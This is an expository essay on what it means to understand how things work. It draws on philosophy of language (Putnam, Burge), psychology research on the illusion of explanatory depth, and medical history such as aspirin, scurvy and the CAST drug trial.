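Writers on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, often discuss whether someone has a "gears-level" understanding. The phrase comes from *Gears in understanding*, a 2017 post by Valentine. He imagines a box with a gear sticking out at each end. If we turn the left-hand gear anticlockwise, the right-hand one could turn either way, for all we know. If Joe looks inside and says the right-hand gear turns clockwise, we have some reason to believe him.

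Then we open the box and see the gears. Meshed gears turn in opposite directions, so the last of three in a row turns the same way as the first, which here is anticlockwise. Now either Joe is wrong or we are wrong about the gears, however many people agree with him.

Valentine proposes three tests of how far a model has gears:

1. If the model makes a false prediction, how much else can we infer from the failure?
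2. How incoherent is it to imagine that the model is right but one part of it is different?
3. If we forgot one part, could we work it out from the rest?

He applies them to adding 25 and 18. Pupils learn to add 5 and 8, write down 3 and carry the 1. A pupil can do this correctly without knowing what the 1 stands for. A pupil who does know will say that 5 and 8 make 13, which is one ten and three ones, so the extra ten joins the 20 and the 10 to make 40, and the answer is 43.

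Both pupils get 43, but suppose they forget the rule about carrying. The first might write 33, or even 313, and notice nothing wrong. The second would notice that she had an extra ten to add. Or suppose they count out 25 tokens and 18 more, and get a total of 42. The second pupil would be sure that she had miscounted or made a mistake in the sum, while the first might conclude that this kind of addition doesn't work for tokens. They would also differ in the ability to handle similar cases, which Hills describes. To add 2 hours 50 minutes and 1 hour 40 minutes, the second pupil can see that sixty of the ninety minutes make an hour, which gives 4 hours 30 minutes.

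John Wentworth, another LessWrong writer, gives a different test in *Gears vs Behavior* (2019). A model has gears if it makes predictions about the inside of a system that could be false even if all its predictions about the outside were true. His example is a gearbox with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. Statisticians could record hundreds of thousands of turns of the crank and learn to predict the wheel's motion almost perfectly. We can call the result a behavioural model, which describes what a system does for each input but not what is inside it. The statisticians' model would fit a box of three gears and a box of five equally well.

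Such a model can fail when conditions change. The data may include only speeds at which a person can turn a crank, and then someone attaches a motor. Or the lid may have a switch that disconnects the gears and that nobody has touched before. Wentworth's real example is the Phillips curve, named after an economist who found that for almost a century inflation had been high when unemployment was low. Some people concluded that governments could keep unemployment low by allowing permanent inflation. The economists Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps predicted this would fail, because workers and firms would come to expect the inflation and act accordingly. In the 1970s inflation and unemployment were both high.

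These two tests can give different results, because Valentine is asking how closely a person's beliefs are connected and Wentworth is asking whether any of them are about the parts. If we forget a gas's temperature, we can work it out from the other quantities in pV = nRT, so the law easily passes Valentine's third test. It fails Wentworth's because it would be just as accurate if gases weren't made of molecules. The second pupil's grasp of carrying also passes Valentine's tests, but it isn't a prediction about anything's internal parts.

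Neither test requires a complete mechanism. Someone who has counted the gears can predict which way the wheel will turn without knowing what metal the gears are made of. Wentworth also describes a case of very partial knowledge. In the nineteenth century the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times and found that some faces came up more often than others. In 1979 the physicist E. T. Jaynes inferred from the results that one die was not quite a cube, with the distance between its 3 and 4 faces slightly different from the distances between the other two pairs of opposite faces. Anyone who had the die could check this with callipers. Wentworth did not try to work out the size of the difference, but the conclusion is still about the die itself as well as the rolls.

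A model can pass the tests and still be false; Valentine is explicit that accuracy is a separate virtue. Gamow's scheme for building proteins in holes in the DNA helix had plenty of gears, but it was wrong. A model can also be useful without gears. Wentworth accepts that a behavioural model can predict very well if there is plenty of data and the system doesn't change. Valentine says that most of our models, including his own model of his mother, are missing gears somewhere, and that it is better to notice the gaps than to stop using the models.

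### The illusion of explanatory depth

People are not good at noticing gaps in their understanding. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on how well people think they understand everyday things. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. Participants first learned to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener. Next they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, trying to leave no gaps between steps. Finally, they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

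People's ratings of their own understanding fell once they had tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as the names of capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so the participants were not simply overconfident about everything. David Chapman, who writes the website Meaningness, tried the exercise with a can opener and lowered his rating from 6 to 3. He also discovered that his two can openers worked on different principles, which he had never noticed because he used them in the same way.

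Other psychologists have found the same effect. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, extended the work to children in two studies, each with 48 children from each of three school years. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion for devices in three preregistered studies with a total of 607 people. They had expected it to be stronger in people who felt powerful, but power made little difference.

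The fall in ratings may not come only from people discovering that they can't explain a zip and correcting their opinion of how well they understand zips. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one thing can also lower people's ratings of their understanding of something unrelated. Trying to explain a zip seems to make people more modest in general, so we can't use the size of the fall to measure how much they had overrated their understanding of zips in particular.

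People may also interpret the question differently before and after they try to explain. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) points out that someone who picks up a wireless speaker and asks "How does this work?" probably wants to know which button to press. A person who gives herself a 6 for the can opener may be rating how well she can use it, and only realise when she has to write an explanation that the psychologist meant the blades and the wheel. Rozenblit and Keil tried to prevent this by teaching participants the scale first, but they may still have gone back to answering the easier question about use.

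Even so, people do get mechanisms wrong. Many adults who draw a bicycle from memory run the chain round both wheels, which would make the bicycle impossible to steer. Someone who feels sure she knows how a helicopter flies may not know how the pilot makes it go forwards instead of hovering.

In *Folkscience*, Keil (2003) argues that people have skeletal but useful expectations about how things work, which they fill in when they need to, and that they are fairly good at judging which experts to rely on. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2012) calls laypeople's explanations coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and adds that scientists may not be so different.

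### Irrelevant detail that persuades

The feeling of understanding can also mislead people about explanations they hear from others. In 2008 Deena Weisberg, Keil and colleagues asked people to judge explanations of well-known findings in psychology, such as that people who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that they have trouble setting aside their own point of view. The bad one was that they make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only restates the finding. For some participants, the researchers added to these explanations that brain scans pointed to frontal lobe circuits known to be involved in self-knowledge. The addition was irrelevant and left the bad explanation just as circular.

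The participants rated how satisfying each explanation was, from −3 to +3. The 81 people with no training in neuroscience could tell good explanations from bad ones, but they rated the bad ones considerably higher when these mentioned the brain. So did 22 students taking a course in cognitive neuroscience. The 48 experts did not, and they rated the good explanations lower when these included irrelevant neuroscience.

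The explanations that mentioned the brain were also longer, so their length might have been what impressed people. In 2015 Weisberg and two colleagues tested this with 322 participants. Longer explanations did score higher, but mentioning neuroscience also raised scores independently of length. In a second study, 255 people chose between a good and a bad explanation. They usually chose the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned the brain.

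The effect may not be limited to neuroscience. In 2016 the same group, led by Emily Hopkins, tested irrelevant details from other sciences, adding chemistry to explanations in biology and physics to explanations in chemistry. People tended to prefer explanations that referred to a more basic science, even when the reference explained nothing. One plausible reason is that such details often do belong to a mechanism, so people take them as a sign that someone has found the mechanism. Someone who can't check whether the frontal lobes are relevant has little else to go on.

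In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), Ylikoski suggests that scientists may make similar mistakes in their own fields. He argues that people's sense of understanding something often doesn't match their actual understanding of it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) adds that people may believe they know whatever they can easily look up.

An explanation can be incomplete without involving an illusion of understanding. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) starts from the premise that scientific explanations are always incomplete, and asks whether scientists therefore always suffer from such illusions. He argues that they can guard against these illusions by treating every explanation as provisional and by writing down in advance what they expect to find. Likewise, someone who says that the spinning blades lift a helicopter, but that she doesn't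 know how it moves forwards, understands part of how it flies and is under no illusion about the rest.

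## Communicating about things whose workings one does not know

A man tells the woman next door that his son has measles, and she keeps her baby at home. She learns what she needs to know, although neither of them could say what the measles virus consists of and they may not even know that a virus causes measles.

The man has used the word "measles" to refer to the same disease doctors do, and he has passed on a true claim about it. He could also pass on some understanding by adding that the virus can stay in the air of a room for up to two hours after an infected person leaves. His listener could then work out that keeping her baby out of the boy's reach isn't enough. People can succeed at one of these things and fail at another. For example, someone can refer to measles but say something false about it, or learn a true fact about it without understanding why it is true.

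### Elms, beeches and gold

It is puzzling that the man can refer to measles at all. He might describe it as an illness that gives children a fever and a rash, but rubella and scarlet fever also fit that description. Putnam discussed this kind of puzzle in his 1975 essay *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, where he admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two were exactly the same. He thought of both as common trees that lose their leaves. Yet he meant elms by "elm", and he would have been wrong if he had called a beech an elm.

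Putnam argued that speakers share the work of using a word, which he called the division of linguistic labour. Many people wear gold rings, some sell them, and a few can test whether a ring is gold. A jeweller might weigh the ring and measure how much water it displaces. A pure gold ring with a volume of 0.3 cubic centimetres weighs 5.8 grams, while a gilded brass ring of the same size weighs about 2.5. Tungsten is almost exactly as dense as gold, so a careful jeweller needs a second test. A customer can ask for a gold ring, and complain if she gets a brass one, without knowing any of this.

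Putnam compared words like "gold" to a steamship, which needs a crew, and contrasted them with tools such as hammers, which one person can use alone. He conjectured that every community has some words that most speakers can use only because others know how to apply them. The word "chair" is different, since anyone who uses it can recognise a chair.

One objection is that jewellers only find out whether a ring is gold and don't determine what "gold" refers to. If every jeweller and chemist disappeared, people who asked for gold would still be asking for gold. That seems right, but it doesn't explain how Putnam could refer to elms. He had picked up the word from people who used it for elms, and he meant to use it as they did. He needed a connection to other speakers, though perhaps not to experts.

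### Words for things nobody understands yet

Sometimes there are no experts to rely on. Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a long and complicated formula, which he shortened to XYZ, instead of H₂O. The liquid looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750 no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. An Englishman of the time and his double on Twin Earth might have had the same sensations and thought the same words. Putnam held that the Englishman's word "water" still referred only to H₂O, and his double's only to XYZ.

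Hilary Putnam argued that someone who teaches the word "water" by pointing to a glass means something like "whatever is the same liquid as this". Finding out which samples are the same liquid may take a great deal of research. The teacher also assumes that the glass contains what people around her usually call water. If it turns out to contain gin, she will withdraw the definition.

Putnam (1970), in *Is Semantics Possible?*, described natural kinds such as gold and lemons as classes whose usual features are held together, or even explained, by "deep-lying mechanisms". On this view, people can talk about water without anyone knowing what makes samples of it alike, as long as something does.

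In 1846 the Danish doctor Peter Panum studied a measles epidemic on the Faroe Islands. He found that the rash appeared about two weeks after exposure, and that old people who had caught measles in an epidemic 65 years earlier did not catch it again. John Enders and Thomas Peebles did not isolate the virus until 1954. Doctors still treat Panum's findings as true claims about measles, which would make little sense if he had meant any illness with that sort of rash.

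The world doesn't always determine what a word refers to, however. In 1863 the French mineralogist Alexis Damour showed that people were using the word "jade" for two different minerals, now called jadeite and nephrite. "The same stone as this" could have referred to either mineral, depending on which carving someone pointed to. People could have decided that only one was real jade, but they kept using the word for both.

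### The man with arthritis in his thigh

Putnam's examples are about what words refer to. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, argued that the way other people use words also affects what a person thinks. His argument has three steps:

1. A man has had arthritis for years and believes many true things about it, such as that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He then tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, but he accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.
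2. Now imagine that the same man had lived in a community where doctors use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. Up to the moment he speaks to his doctor, his body, his sensations and the words he hears are exactly as before.
3. In that community the word does not mean arthritis, and it is hard to see how the man could have acquired the idea of arthritis. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he therefore believes something different, which may well be true.

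The man is physically the same in both cases, but his beliefs differ, and Burge attributes the difference to the man's social surroundings. If Burge is right, people can have beliefs about arthritis even when they are wrong about its dictionary definition. The doctor can also correct the man without knowing what causes arthritis, since the definition only covers where it occurs.

Internalists hold that what people think depends only on what is inside them. They can reply that the man has his own concept, which covers ailments of the thigh as well as the joints. By that concept he was right about his thigh, and the doctor corrected only his English. Gabriel Segal uses "consumerism" for the opposing view that speakers are consumers of public words with public meanings. He objects that "arthritis" and "inflammation of the joints" mean the same, yet the man believes he has arthritis in his thigh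 without believing he has inflamed joints there. If both express the same concept for him, he seems to believe and not believe the same thing.

Burge's defenders can answer that people often accept a claim in one form and reject it in another. A child may know that a film lasts 120 minutes and deny that it lasts two hours. The man's reaction to his doctor also counts in Burge's favour, because he gave up his belief instead of saying that he used the word differently. *Incorrect understanding and concept possession* (2004) argues that no alternative concept matches the man's mistaken understanding. It is hard to say what such a concept would cover, since he has never considered, for example, whether he could have arthritis in his eyelids.

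In *Loar's Compromised Internalism*, Pitt describes a compromise proposed by the philosopher Brian Loar. Loar held that a thought has one kind of content that depends only on what is inside the thinker, and another that depends partly on society and the natural world. The first could explain why the man rubs ointment on his thigh, and the second why his statement to his doctor was false.

The dispute about the man's thoughts matters less for communication. Even an internalist can accept that he told the doctor he had arthritis, in the doctor's sense of the word, because he was speaking their shared language. He referred to arthritis despite his mistake, and the doctor could correct him only because they were talking about the same disease.

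### Whether understanding can be passed on

A tourist can learn where the station is just by asking a stranger. Philosophers call this learning by testimony, and they disagree about whether people can gain understanding in the same way. Alison Hills argues that they can't, because understanding takes abilities that people acquire through practice. Linda Zagzebski similarly holds that a good teacher can only create conditions in which students may come to understand something for themselves. The case of the boy who heard from a firefighter that faulty wiring had burned down his house seems to support them.

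Paulina Sliwa argues in *Understanding and Knowing* (2015) that understanding why something happened is simply knowing why it happened. If she is right, and people can pass on this knowledge by telling others, they can pass on the understanding too. The boy looks like a counterexample, because he seems to know why the house burned down without understanding why. But Hazlett points out in *Understanding and Testimony* that someone in the boy's position might just as naturally say that he doesn't really know why it burned down, only that the wiring was the cause.

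Hazlett also questions whether understanding consists of abilities. He thinks people can explain climate change because they already understand it, so the ability is a result of understanding and not part of it. He adds that some abilities take no practice, and gives the example of the chef Jacques Pépin's test for steak, which anyone can use as soon as they hear it. If you lightly touch your thumb with your index finger, the muscle below the thumb feels like rare meat. Adding the middle finger makes it feel like medium-rare meat, adding the ring finger medium, and adding the little finger well done.

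Kenneth Boyd, in *Testifying Understanding* (2015), argues that people can pass on understanding when the matter is easy to understand, either in general or for the particular hearer. In his baseball example, a pitcher deliberately throws four balls too wide to hit, which lets the batter walk to first base. A fan who wonders why may need to hear only that the next batter is much weaker. Someone who has never watched baseball could hear and believe the same explanation and still find the pitcher's behaviour baffling.

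Boyd seems right about the fan, who understands the pitcher's choice as soon as she hears the reason. Hills could say that the fan still has to connect the facts herself, but every listener has to do some work, even to understand directions to the station. Hills is right that no single sentence would have given the boy much understanding of the fire, but a longer conversation might have, especially if an electrician had shown him a burnt contact and answered his questions. Whether that counts as testimony depends on how narrowly we define the word. Hazlett argues that limiting it to single statements leaves out much of what people do when they explain things.

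A speaker can give someone an understanding that she lacks herself. If a receptionist correctly reads an accurate leaflet about a new drug to a chemist, the chemist may understand how the drug works even though the receptionist knows only what is written in the leaflet.

### One drug, two explanations

Gout is a type of arthritis in which crystals made from uric acid form in a joint, often in the big toe. Suppose a woman with gout asks her doctor how her new tablets, allopurinol, will help. The doctor tells her that she has too much uric acid in her blood and that the tablets will make her body produce less of it, so the crystals in her toe will dissolve over many months.

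A pharmacologist who works on other drugs asks the same doctor the same question. The doctor tells him that allopurinol blocks xanthine oxidase, the enzyme that makes uric acid. The body soon converts the drug into oxypurinol, which also blocks the enzyme. Oxypurinol has a half-life of about 20 hours and leaves the body through the kidneys. The doctor doesn't mention crystals, because the pharmacologist already knows what gout is.

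| Question | What the patient can work out | What the pharmacologist can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Will a tablet stop the pain of an attack tonight? | No, because the crystals dissolve slowly | The same |
| Can she stop taking the tablets once the attacks stop? | No, because uric acid would build up again | The same |
| Why is one dose a day enough? | Nothing | Over 40 per cent of the oxypurinol is left after 24 hours |
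| Why do people with weak kidneys start on a low dose? | Nothing | They clear oxypurinol slowly, so it builds up |
| Is it safe to take with azathioprine, a drug that suppresses the immune system? | Nothing | Not at the usual dose, because the body uses the same enzyme to break down a product of azathioprine |

If the woman takes azathioprine, the interaction could damage her bone marrow. She can't work this out from what the doctor has said, but the doctor can tell her not to take the two drugs together without specialist advice. She can safely follow that instruction without understanding the reason for it.

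A good explanation for the patient may also need a warning that the pharmacologist's doesn't. Attacks of gout often become more frequent in the first few months of treatment, as the crystals break up. If the doctor doesn't mention this, the patient may reasonably conclude from the rest of the explanation that the tablets aren't working, and stop taking them.

### Feeling that one understands because others do

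Relying on other people's knowledge can affect how well people think they understand things. Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb tested this in four experiments, published in 2016 as *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*. Participants read about invented natural phenomena, including a new kind of glowing rock and a weather system with helium rain (Brown University, 2016). They learned either that scientists understood the phenomenon or that scientists did not yet understand it, but read no explanation in either case. They then rated their own understanding of it.

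The first experiment had 69 participants. Across the experiments, people generally rated themselves low, but slightly and consistently higher when scientists understood the phenomenon. In the second experiment, this difference disappeared if the scientists were keeping their explanation secret.

The result about secrecy makes it less likely that people assumed the rock must be fairly easy to understand if scientists could explain it, because that assumption would apply equally to a secret explanation. It seems more likely that people gave themselves some credit for what they could look up. Hazlett mentions Samuel Johnson's remark that we either know a subject ourselves or know where to find information about it. The participants might have been right to claim a little of the second kind of knowledge, but they couldn't have said what would make the rock glow more brightly.

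Sloman and Rabb concluded that people fail to distinguish their own knowledge from other people's. The low ratings suggest a weaker conclusion, because most participants seem to have realised that they understood very little. Even so, a small effect could contribute to the illusion of explanatory depth, since nearly everything people use is understood by somebody else.

In *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, Fullerton, Sloman and Chan tested the same idea in China and reported the result they had predicted. Sloman's group has also found the effect with proposed government policies. Sloman took part in all of this research, so a replication by an unconnected group would be stronger evidence.

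### When nothing fixes what a word refers to

People can talk about gold without knowing its atomic structure because other people, or samples of gold, determine what they mean by the word. Suppose a shopkeeper says her herbal tea removes toxins from the body. A customer asks which toxins, and she can't name any. If she had a particular substance in mind, such as lead, a chemist could test whether people who drink the tea have less of it in their blood. But if neither she nor the tea's maker can point to a substance or to someone who knows what it is, the chemist has nothing to measure. The customer may think he has learned something about the tea, but neither he nor anyone else knows what it is supposed to do.

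Experts can be in a similar position without knowing it. Uranus was not moving as expected, and in 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet must be to pull it off course. Observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that place. In 1859 he used similar reasoning to explain a small oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers named the supposed planet Vulcan, discussed its size and distance from the sun, and reported several sightings. But Vulcan did not exist, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with his new theory of gravity. Le Verrier had known no more about what Neptune was made of than about Vulcan, but his claims about Neptune referred to a real planet.

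## Medicine, tools and skills that work before anyone knows why

People can use a treatment, tool or skill successfully long before anyone knows how it works. The German company Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors prescribed it for pain, fever and inflammation for seventy-two years before a pharmacologist showed what it does in the body.

### Aspirin before 1971

Someone who takes an aspirin for a headache and feels better an hour later can't tell whether the tablet helped, because most headaches pass anyway. Researchers can find out by giving aspirin to a randomly chosen half of a large group and a dummy tablet to the other half. This is an intervention in Woodward's sense, because apart from the tablet, the two halves should differ only by chance. If far more people recover in the aspirin group, the aspirin made the difference, even if no one knows how it works.

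*Special issue—before translational medicine* describes a British trial, published in 1954, which found that aspirin and cortisone seemed equally good for rheumatoid arthritis. The rheumatologist Copeman objected that the trial had many faults, and he trusted the good results of prolonged cortisone treatment at the West London Hospital more. Both sides could argue this without knowing how either drug worked. But two useless drugs would also perform equally, so the trial is evidence for aspirin only if we already know that cortisone works.

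Biochemists abandoned several theories of how aspirin works, but this gave patients no reason to stop taking it. *The mechanism of action of aspirin* (Vane and Botting, 2003) describes these theories, most of which were about enzymes that aspirin-like drugs block in the laboratory. Blocking these enzymes usually took a higher concentration of the drug than patients have in their blood, and the drugs that blocked an enzyme best were not the best at reducing inflammation. Nor could anyone explain convincingly why blocking the enzymes should relieve pain or lower a fever.

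John Vane, a British pharmacologist, was studying substances that guinea pig lungs release during an allergic reaction. They include prostaglandins, which can cause fever and inflammation, and the lungs released less of them after a dose of aspirin. One weekend in 1971, Vane reasoned that because the lungs released far more prostaglandin than they stored, they must be making it during the reaction, and aspirin might be stopping them. That Monday he broke up some lung tissue, added the raw material for prostaglandins, and tested several drugs on it. Aspirin and two related drugs reduced production, more so at higher doses. Morphine, which relieves pain in a different way, had little or no effect. In 1972 Vane and three colleagues pointed out that the amounts of the drugs needed to reduce production were within the range found in patients' blood.

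Aspirin permanently disables cyclooxygenase, an enzyme cells use to make prostaglandins. Prostaglandins contribute to pain, but some also protect the stomach from its own acid, which is why aspirin both eases pain and upsets the stomach. Patients had known about both effects for decades before researchers discovered this mechanism.

### How the navy lost a cure for scurvy

A comparison is evidence only about the treatment people tested. If they don't know which part of the treatment matters, they may later change that part without noticing.

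In May 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind chose twelve sailors with scurvy on HMS *Salisbury*, fed them the same diet and treated them in pairs. One pair drank a quart of cider a day. Other pairs took dilute sulphuric acid, vinegar, sea water, or a paste of garlic, mustard seed and other ingredients. The last pair ate two oranges and a lemon each day. The fruit ran out after six days, but by then one of the two was fit for duty and the other was well enough to nurse the rest.

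Lind thought scurvy had several causes, including damp air that blocked perspiration. In *A Treatise of the Scurvy* (1753) he recommended preserving lemon and orange juice by heating it slowly for hours until it turned to syrup. The syrup was still sour, but the heat had destroyed most of what cures scurvy. A second trial comparing the syrup with fresh fruit would have revealed the problem.

In 1795, the British navy began issuing its sailors lemon juice that had not been boiled down. Haslar, the naval hospital near Portsmouth, admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780 and only two in 1806. The navy had what Wentworth calls a behavioural model: sailors who drank the juice did not get scurvy.

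From the 1860s the navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with limes from British colonies in the West Indies. Many doctors believed that the acid in the juice prevented scurvy, and limes are more acidic than lemons, so the change seemed harmless or even an improvement. In 1918 Harriette Chick and her colleagues at the Lister Institute in London tested the two juices on animals and found that fresh lime juice was only about a quarter as effective as fresh lemon juice, and that preserved lime juice was almost useless. About 10 milligrams of vitamin C a day prevents scurvy. By modern measurements, an ounce of lemon juice contains about 13 milligrams, so an ounce of juice a quarter as strong would provide only about 3.

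Few people noticed at first, because steamships had shortened voyages and sailors seldom went long without fresh food. Polar explorers still went long periods without it. George Nares took lime juice to the Arctic in 1875, but scurvy broke out among his men and he had to cut the expedition short. Doctors began to doubt that juice had ever prevented scurvy, and some blamed poisons in badly preserved meat. Men on Robert Scott's first Antarctic expedition developed scurvy in 1902 and recovered after eating fresh seal meat. Their recovery fitted the poison theory, because fresh meat isn't tainted, but we now know that fresh meat also contains a little vitamin C.

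In 1907 the Norwegian researchers Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich found that guinea pigs fed only grain developed scurvy. The choice of animal was lucky, because most mammals make their own vitamin C and would have stayed healthy. In 1932 Albert Szent-Györgyi's group in Hungary and Charles Glen King's in the United States identified vitamin C as a substance Szent-Györgyi had isolated four years earlier.

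Ships' surgeons could have prevented scurvy without knowing its mechanism, but they needed to know which ingredient made the difference, or at least to have a quick way of testing each new batch of juice. Chick needed only guinea pigs and monkeys to show that lime juice was weak, fourteen years before anyone identified vitamin C. Biochemists later found that the body needs the vitamin to make strong collagen, the protein that holds skin, gums and blood vessels together.

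### A partial mechanism that misled doctors

The navy's doctors went wrong because they had a mistaken theory of why juice worked. In the 1980s heart specialists went wrong with a theory that was largely true. It supported a simple argument:

1. After a heart attack, people whose hearts often produce extra beats are more likely to die suddenly.
2. An extra beat can set off a fatal rhythm.
3. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress extra beats.
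4. So these drugs should prevent deaths.

Doctors were already prescribing the drugs for this purpose when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began to test the conclusion in 1987. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), the patients' average age was 61 and they had at least six extra beats an hour. Each patient tried the drugs first and entered the trial only if the drugs suppressed the extra beats, so the third step of the argument was true of everyone in it.

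The organisers of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) stopped giving encainide and flecainide in April 1989 because too many patients were dying. Pratt and Moye's *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* reports that, in the preliminary results, the drugs increased deaths from abnormal rhythms 3.6-fold. Of the 1,498 patients in the final analysis, 432 took encainide and 425 took its placebo, according to the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989*. The other 641 were divided between flecainide and its placebo. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the number of deaths after an average of ten months, and Wiki Journal Club gives the rates for particular causes.

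| Outcome | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
| Death from an abnormal rhythm, or cardiac arrest | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| Death from a heart attack with shock | 1.5% | 0.4% |

The difference in total deaths is 4.8 percentage points, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when the organisers stopped that part early too because of excess deaths.

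Encainide and flecainide block sodium channels in heart muscle, which slows the electrical signal that makes the heart contract. The usual explanation of the deaths is that in damaged muscle a slow signal can circle back and excite cells that have just recovered, which can start a fatal rhythm. On this explanation, the drugs removed one possible trigger but made the heart more vulnerable to others.

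CAST doesn't show which of the first two steps was weak. Extra beats might be only a sign of a damaged heart, in which case suppressing them would never have saved anyone. Or they might sometimes kill, but the drugs' other effects outweighed the benefit of suppressing them. Either way, the doctors mistakenly treated the one path they knew about as the only one. No study of how well the drugs suppressed extra beats could have corrected this mistake, because the drugs did suppress them.

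### Whether causal claims need evidence of mechanism

These cases bear on a dispute about medical evidence. In *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007), the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that, to establish causation, doctors normally need evidence that the cause changes how often the effect occurs and evidence that a mechanism connects the two. Statistics alone can mislead because two things may occur together by chance or through a shared cause. Knowing a mechanism isn't enough either, since another mechanism may counteract it, as in CAST.

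Russo and Williamson cite the case of the Hungarian doctor Ignaz Semmelweis. In April 1847, about 18 per cent of the mothers in his Vienna maternity clinic died. In May he made the doctors wash their hands in a chlorine solution after dissecting corpses, and by the summer the death rate was about 2 per cent. Most of his colleagues still rejected his explanation, that doctors were carrying particles from corpses to the mothers. Handwashing became widely accepted among doctors only after others had developed the germ theory of disease.

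Doctors wanted a mechanism, but the history doesn't show that they were right to wait for one. A fall from 18 per cent to 2 was good evidence that washing saved lives, and washing cost very little. The philosopher Jeremy Howick similarly argues that comparisons between patients can be enough to establish that a treatment works, and his examples include aspirin and general anaesthesia. He thinks reasoning from mechanisms has a poor record, and he uses CAST as a warning. Still, in a 2011 paper he accepts such reasoning as evidence if the known mechanism has no important gaps and the reasoning allows for the treatment's other possible effects.

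The best case for Russo and Williamson comes from a trial that the Israeli doctor Leonard Leibovici ran in 2000. He took the records of 3,393 people who had been in hospital with blood infections between 1990 and 1996 and divided them at random into two groups. Someone then said a short prayer for one of the groups, years after all the patients had recovered or died. The patients in that group had spent less time in hospital (p = 0.01) and had had shorter fevers (p = 0.04). Hardly anyone concludes that the prayer shortened the fevers, and the obvious reason is that there is no known mechanism by which it could.

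Howick can accept this without accepting the thesis. Good evidence that no mechanism could exist is a reason to distrust a surprising statistical result, but that doesn't mean doctors need evidence of a mechanism before they can trust an unsurprising result. In 1950 nobody had a good account of how aspirin lowers a fever, but there was no reason to think it couldn't.

The thesis also becomes weaker when its defenders spell out what they mean by evidence of mechanism. The philosopher Phyllis Illari points out that doctors may need evidence that some mechanism exists without knowing what it is. Aspirin is then no counterexample, because by 1950 doctors had plenty of evidence that it did something in the body. But a large, well-run trial is itself evidence that some mechanism exists, since chance and bias would be unlikely to produce its result. If such a trial counts as both kinds of evidence,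 Howick would mostly give doctors the same advice as Russo and Williamson. They would still disagree about small or badly run trials, where laboratory evidence of a mechanism could help decide whether to believe the result.

### A wheel that improved faster than its makers' understanding

Aspirin's inventors knew some chemistry, but many traditional tools, such as bows and kayaks, are so well designed that anthropologists wonder whether anyone ever understood how they work. Some argue that people copy what works, keep the occasional improvement, and after many generations have a tool better than any of them could have designed.

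In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues published an experiment on this idea with 140 people, mostly students, in the French city of Lille. Each participant tried to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping track one metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible wheels. The wheel is easier to set spinning if the weights are near the axle, and it gets a better start if the top and right-hand weights are further out than the others. The fastest wheels strike a balance between these two effects.

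The participants worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts and then passed the last two wheels and their speeds to the next person. They earned more money for faster wheels, including those built by the next person in the chain. After their attempts, they took a test of understanding, in which they said which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster or whether there would be no difference. In five pairs the wheels differed in how easily they would spin, and in the other five in where their weight was centred.

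In the first 14 chains, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first person to 145.7 for the fifth, so the wheel took about 25 seconds to cover the metre instead of 29. The fastest possible speed was about 154, so the chains had closed more than two-thirds of the gap. But scores on the test did not rise, averaging 4.60 out of 10 for the first person and 4.47 for the fifth, where guessing would give 3.33.

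In another 14 chains, participants also wrote a short theory for the next person, beginning "The wheel covers the distance faster when…". Speeds rose at about the same rate as before. Of the 56 people who received a theory, 15 received one about how easily the wheel spins, 17 one about where its weight is centred, and 6 one that covered both. The other 18 theories were irrelevant. People whose theory covered one of the two factors scored better on that half of the test and worse on the other half. For example, those with a theory about spinning mostly built compact, balanced wheels, so they had little chance to see what an unbalanced one would do. Overall, understanding barely changed, though people at the end of these chains did slightly better than those at the end of the chains without theories.

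#### Criticism and replications

The French psychologist François Osiurak and his colleagues thought the test might have hidden an improvement. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* explains that "no difference" was always the wrong answer. Participants who expected each answer to be right about equally often could have lost up to a third of the marks. That would have affected everyone in a chain, so it wouldn't create a false result, but it would leave less room for scores to rise.

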